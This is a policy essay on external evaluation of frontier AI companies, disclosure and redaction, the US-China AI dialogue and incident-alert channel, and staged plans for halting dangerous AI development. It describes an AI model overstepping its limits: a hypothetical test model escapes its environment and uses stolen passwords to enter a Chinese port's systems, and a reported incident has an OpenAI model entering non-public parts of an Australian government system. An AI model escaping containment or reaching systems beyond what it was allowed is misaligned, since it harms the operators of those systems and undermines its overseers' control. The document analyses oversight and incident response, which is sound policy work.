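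OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes two further arrangements. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company Goodfire will study what happens inside models. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an inspector.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack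 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Conversations with staff are important because an outsider may not know which records to ask for. At OpenAI, Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom the company has approved in advance. Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how that limits the conclusions.

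These arrangements are only partly verification, because the company still controls most of the evidence. A company would find it hard to forge a large archive of training transcripts, but could easily leave out an awkward one. OpenAI and METR agreed on which training run METR would examine, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. A financial auditor, by contrast, can at least confirm a company's balance with its bank.

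### What the public did not see

METR has already shown what deeper access can reveal. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

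The public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report could not have judged this nearly as well.

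METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced in October.

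Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it had the right to veto the review altogether. That review relied solely on the company's internal risk report. The two reviews covered different subjects, but they suggest that evaluators who see more will also have more that they cannot publish. This resembles Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, except that the company fears helping a competitor.

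### Have the reports changed what companies do?

The best-documented changes are to testing procedures and the text of reports. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models in 2025, it asked outsiders to review how it estimated the worst that a criminal could do by retraining the models. It changed the procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and expected the public version to follow. These corrections are useful, but neither company announced that it would hold back a model as a result.

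There is no clear public case in which a disclosure law delayed a release or made a company strengthen its safeguards. The best-known recent delay is that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. If OpenAI had released the model, it would have had to describe its risk assessments in California and give its test results to the AI Office. These requirements may have made the decision easier, but OpenAI did not cite them as a reason.

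The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence against disclosure. SB 53 is less than a year old, and European fines became possible only in August. A company that quietly fixes a model to avoid publishing a bad result also has little reason to announce it. Researchers could in principle compare developers just above and just below California's revenue threshold, but there are far too few for a convincing test.

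A company can also adopt reporting while it relaxes a limit. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and its revised policy committed it to regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that it would not help to stop if less careful competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, and the reports have given outsiders more to criticise, but the revised policy limits training less than the old one did.

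The remaining thresholds work a little like triggers, since a company states in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour them even when they believe a particular case should not count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that a company may relax a rule on good evidence, but thinks the evidence should have to be much stronger when a decision is pending. METR's doubt about the early warning threshold illustrates the problem. If the company both sets the level and decides whether a model has reached it, an outside reviewer can disagree in public but cannot trigger the response.

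Accidents have produced faster changes than scheduled reports. Altman promised access for evaluators after details of the Hugging Face break-in alarmed the field, and Anthropic made a similar commitment the same month. Both companies acted within weeks, though OpenAI's programme was narrower than Altman had promised. This suggests that publicity can influence a company when it reveals something specific and alarming, which the Hiroshima reports rarely do because they describe good practice in general terms.

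Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The findings could influence decisions at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and has the authority to delay a release. The committee can therefore act on evidence that the public will never see, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

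## The US-China AI dialogue and plans for agreement in stages

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. So far they have not agreed on measurement rules, regular reports or any limits, though the talks could produce rules for both measurement and reporting. Researchers have proposed plans that go much further and end in a verified halt to the most dangerous AI development.

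### From Beijing to New York

The previous official dialogue took place in May 2024, under Joe Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume government talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but they did not formalise the arrangement until September.

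On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The United States proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during these talks, under the mechanism they use for trade (quoted in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

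Putting AI under the trade talks has some advantages, because Bessent and He meet often and can offer each other valuable concessions, such as lower tariffs. But neither man's department tests AI models, and a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the AI talks. The timing was also awkward, because twelve days earlier three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

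### AI or "super intelligence"?

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their summit in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own description. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
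| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless if the term is only a new name for AI, but if it covers only the most advanced systems, the two governments have agreed to different things. An ordinary trading program that crashed a stock exchange would be an incident under the Chinese text but perhaps not under the American one. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had to settle a similar disagreement about scout cars before they could count tanks.

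The dates differ slightly too. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one.

Neither text mentions tests or safeguards. Bessent added these in a November speech in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list pre-release tests or human authority over important decisions, two topics Bessent expected to discuss. An exchange of testing practices would be the closest thing to a first step towards a measurement rule, especially since China is outside the international network that runs joint tests.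 So far, only Washington has publicly put such an exchange on the agenda.

### The November round

Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the promised November round had taken place. On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, and called the subject "still a work in progress" (Prokerala, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later there was still no public date. On 24 November, a caption published with Abiri's commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), described the next dialogue as set for November. The officials may have met privately or let the date slip, but they have published no result.

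Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military operations. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that agreement.

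This promise comes closer to a limit than anything else the two governments have said about AI, and they made it without first measuring or reporting anything. It was probably easy to make, because neither army wants a machine to start a war on its own and neither government can see into the other's command posts to check. A human's involvement also guarantees little, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in charge but may have little real control.

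A broader agreement did not seem any closer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, at the same summit, opposed global regulation that he said could constrain AI. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An alert without a threshold

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the September agreement, but the governments have not said publicly which incidents qualify, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

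A communication channel helps little if one side does not want to use it, as happened in two crises between the United States and China. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A rule that an official must acknowledge every alert within an hour, even if only to confirm receipt, would be a modest improvement.

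Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the two sides should name points of contact, agree on classes of incident and write procedures for emergencies. He thinks this would require only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that approval by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

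The Asia Society seems right that this is the harder part. A duty officer can pass on a message, but somebody must also find out within hours what a private company's model has done. Companies have no announced role in the channel, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element.

### An accident at a port

A hypothetical case shows why these gaps matter. Suppose that an American company is testing a new model, and the model breaks out of its test environment. It uses stolen passwords to enter the computers of a Chinese port, and the cranes stop for six hours. Nobody gets hurt, and the port loses $20 million. Its engineers trace the intrusion to servers in the United States. The two governments would have to make these decisions:

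| Decision | What is known in this case | What the governments would need to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the incident qualify? | No injuries and modest damage, but it looks like sabotage | Whether harm or the risk of misunderstanding sets the threshold |
| Who must tell Washington? | Only the company knows that its model escaped | A duty on companies, with a deadline in hours |
| What goes into the alert? | The time, the servers and whether the model has stopped | A standard form that leaves out sensitive details of the model |
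| What must Beijing do? | It may be preparing to retaliate | An acknowledgement, and a period in which to investigate |
| How does the case end? | Beijing doubts that it was an accident | What evidence Washington must provide |

A threshold based on harm would probably miss this incident. The damage falls far short of what California's SB 53 defines as a catastrophe, so the company might have no duty to report the break-in. Even if it did, the law's ordinary deadline would be far too long. Washington could easily learn of the incident from Beijing. The channel should therefore let a government ask about an incident as well as announce one.

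A better test would be whether the other government could reasonably mistake the event for a deliberate attack. The port incident clearly passes. If a model caused the same $20 million loss at an American port, that event would not pass, and Washington would not need to alert Beijing.

Real incidents have come close to this. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing might well have assumed that American intelligence was responsible.

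Suppose that Washington sends an alert about the port. Beijing can check the times and server addresses against the port's own records, which the United States doesn't control, but it can't verify that nobody ordered the intrusion. The best evidence would be the company's test logs, but these might also reveal how the model got in, which is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again. A government could also carry out a deliberate attack and then report it as an accident, and a rule that forgave every reported incident would encourage this.

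Notices of missile launches avoid most of these difficulties because the other side would see the launch anyway. An alert about the stopped cranes is similar, since Beijing already knows about them and both sides gain from a quick explanation. But if the model had only copied some files and the port had not noticed, sending an alert would mean admitting to an intrusion that might otherwise have stayed secret. Governments will probably use the channel to report conspicuous accidents but not hidden ones, unless they expect the other side to find out.

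### Starting with narrow exchanges

Most experts who have commented on the talks want them to start small. A Chinese scholar whom the newsletter aisafetychina summarises calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, talks about terminology and types of risk, and a means of communicating about incidents. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though EconoTimes reports that he warned distrust could hinder even these. ThePrint quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, who suggests that both sides share observations and jointly monitor safety incidents.

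An exercise seems especially useful because the participants could practise on an invented incident, such as the one at the port, without having to disclose a real weakness. Each side would find out whether its officials could reach the right company at night and whether the other side understood the alert. Shared terminology would also help, as the disagreement over "super intelligence" has shown.

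Joint monitoring would be difficult. A shared register of incidents would be incomplete if each government left out those that embarrassed it, and misleading if one reported much more than the other. An open country with active journalists might appear to have the more dangerous AI industry only because more of its accidents became public. The governments could begin by practising classifying incidents that companies or newspapers had already disclosed.

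None of these proposals includes a trigger for moving to limits, so officials could hold exercises every year for a decade without getting any closer to one. Supporters may not mind, since reducing misunderstandings would be worthwhile anyway.

### Plans that end in a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Researchers there propose halting dangerous AI development through a staged process. Governments would start with voluntary transparency, then test verification methods, and stop the development once those methods worked.

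This order makes sense because a government risks little in the first stage, when it chooses what to disclose. In the second, inspectors and engineers can make mistakes without endangering anyone. By the time a government has to stop its own companies, it has seen whether the system can detect cheating. The step from the second stage to the third is the weak point, because a government that doesn't want a halt can always ask for another test. NATO and the Warsaw Pact similarly spent years arguing over figures that neither side would accept as good enough.

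Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty for the halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would limit AI training and monitor even small clusters of chips. The treaty would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms could make a model dangerous even if it was trained with less compute than the limit. The halt would last until AI development could continue safely.

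A party could withdraw with a year's notice, and would have to spend that year helping the others confirm that it could not build the prohibited systems afterwards. These terms are much stricter than New START's, which required three months' notice. A country that left New START would have needed months or years to load its spare warheads, whereas one that left an AI halt with 100,000 advanced chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A government angry enough to leave seems unlikely to cooperate for a year unless the others could cut off its supply of chips.

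*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, puts limits first. Countries would prohibit the development of superintelligence for 20 years, starting with national measures, and would then build international institutions to keep the prohibition stable. The plan assumes that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, so governments should stop companies from building one while scientists find out. This avoids a long reporting phase in which the danger grows, but it requires the first country to limit its companies before it can be sure that its rival is doing the same, which Washington says it will not do.

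Governments could reduce that risk by starting with a limit that outsiders can already check fairly well. A ceiling on the largest computing clusters is the obvious candidate, though it would be much weaker than either plan's final goal.

A third possibility is to prepare verification while negotiations continue. Engineers could begin the five years of work that Harack and colleagues called for before governments agree on limits. If the governments never reached an agreement, they would lose only the cost of the research. The two sides would still have to share some of that research, because neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone.

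### The cost of waiting

AI companies will keep buying chips while governments talk. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If yearly additions grow by a constant factor *g*, then after *t* years they will be

additions after *t* years = today's additions × *g*ᵗ

At Epoch AI's rate, a three-year reporting phase ends with yearly additions 2.5³, or about 16, times larger than today's, and a five-year phase with additions about 98 times larger. Growth may well slow down, since it was roughly sixfold in 2023. The next table shows how much this matters:

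| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 7.6 times |
| 2-fold | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 2.5-fold (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.5 times | 15.6 times | 97.7 times |

If governments froze yearly additions of computing power at the level reached on signing, a three-year delay would allow about 16 times as much to be added each year, assuming Epoch AI's growth rate. Even slow growth would raise that limit during a delay.

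Now suppose that they instead capped total capacity at today's level, and that the total also grew 2.5-fold a year until the cap took effect. Owners would have to switch off 94 percent of their capacity if the cap took effect after three years, and 99 percent after five. They would have spent a great deal of money on those chips and would fight hard to keep using them, so a ceiling that is only inconvenient now could become politically impossible.

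More efficient training would make the problem worse. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, yearly additions after three years would be worth about 125 times today's, rather than 16 times.

If governments tracked new AI chips during a three-year wait, the million or so existing chips that researchers might never locate would become a much smaller share of the world's computing power. But that many hidden chips could still train a dangerous model.

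These figures measure computing power, not danger, and companies will use much of the new capacity to serve customers. They also do not show that reporting caused the delay. If no government would accept a limit in 2027, a reporting phase that ends in 2030 has not displaced one. The calculation is a reason not to start with reporting only if an earlier limit was possible, or if the reporting phase itself made governments feel less need for one.

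### If verification takes five years anyway

Supporters of reporting first can reply that a strict limit has to wait for verification in any case. If the verification hardware takes five years to develop, a three-year reporting phase need not delay the limit.

This is true only if governments work on reporting and verification hardware at the same time. If they spend three years on reporting before starting on the hardware, the limit would take effect after eight years. By then, at Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, yearly additions would be about 1,500 times today's. If they start both now, the limit would take effect after five years, when yearly additions would be about 98 times today's. Growth could hardly continue at that rate for eight years, because power stations and chip factories take too long to build, but starting both now is better at any positive growth rate. The length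 of the reporting phase matters less than whether engineers are working on verification during it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has mentioned such work in anything it has published about the dialogue.

The reply also applies less to limits that need no new hardware, such as a ceiling on very large clusters.

### Would a slowdown help the rival?

Many American officials and executives object to any slowdown. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using. In one essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown to improve safety but also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world".

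The objection is strong when only one country slows down. If American companies are eight months ahead and stop for six months while Chinese companies continue, the lead shrinks to two months. If both sides stop, the lead stays at eight months. If China secretly continues during a joint halt and the United States discovers this after four months, the United States is still four months ahead and can resume. On this simple view, the leader stays ahead as long as it can detect cheating in less time than its lead. In practice, it can't count on this, because a lead in AI is hard to measure and one breakthrough could erase it.

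China has no such cushion. If the United States cheated, China would fall further behind, and if neither side cheated, the agreement would keep it in second place. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. China would therefore need better verification than the United States would, or something in return for accepting second place.

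Washington could offer China more access to chips, but it is tightening its restrictions. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a licence, but had ordered few because it wanted to develop its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for limits on AI and less power to enforce them.
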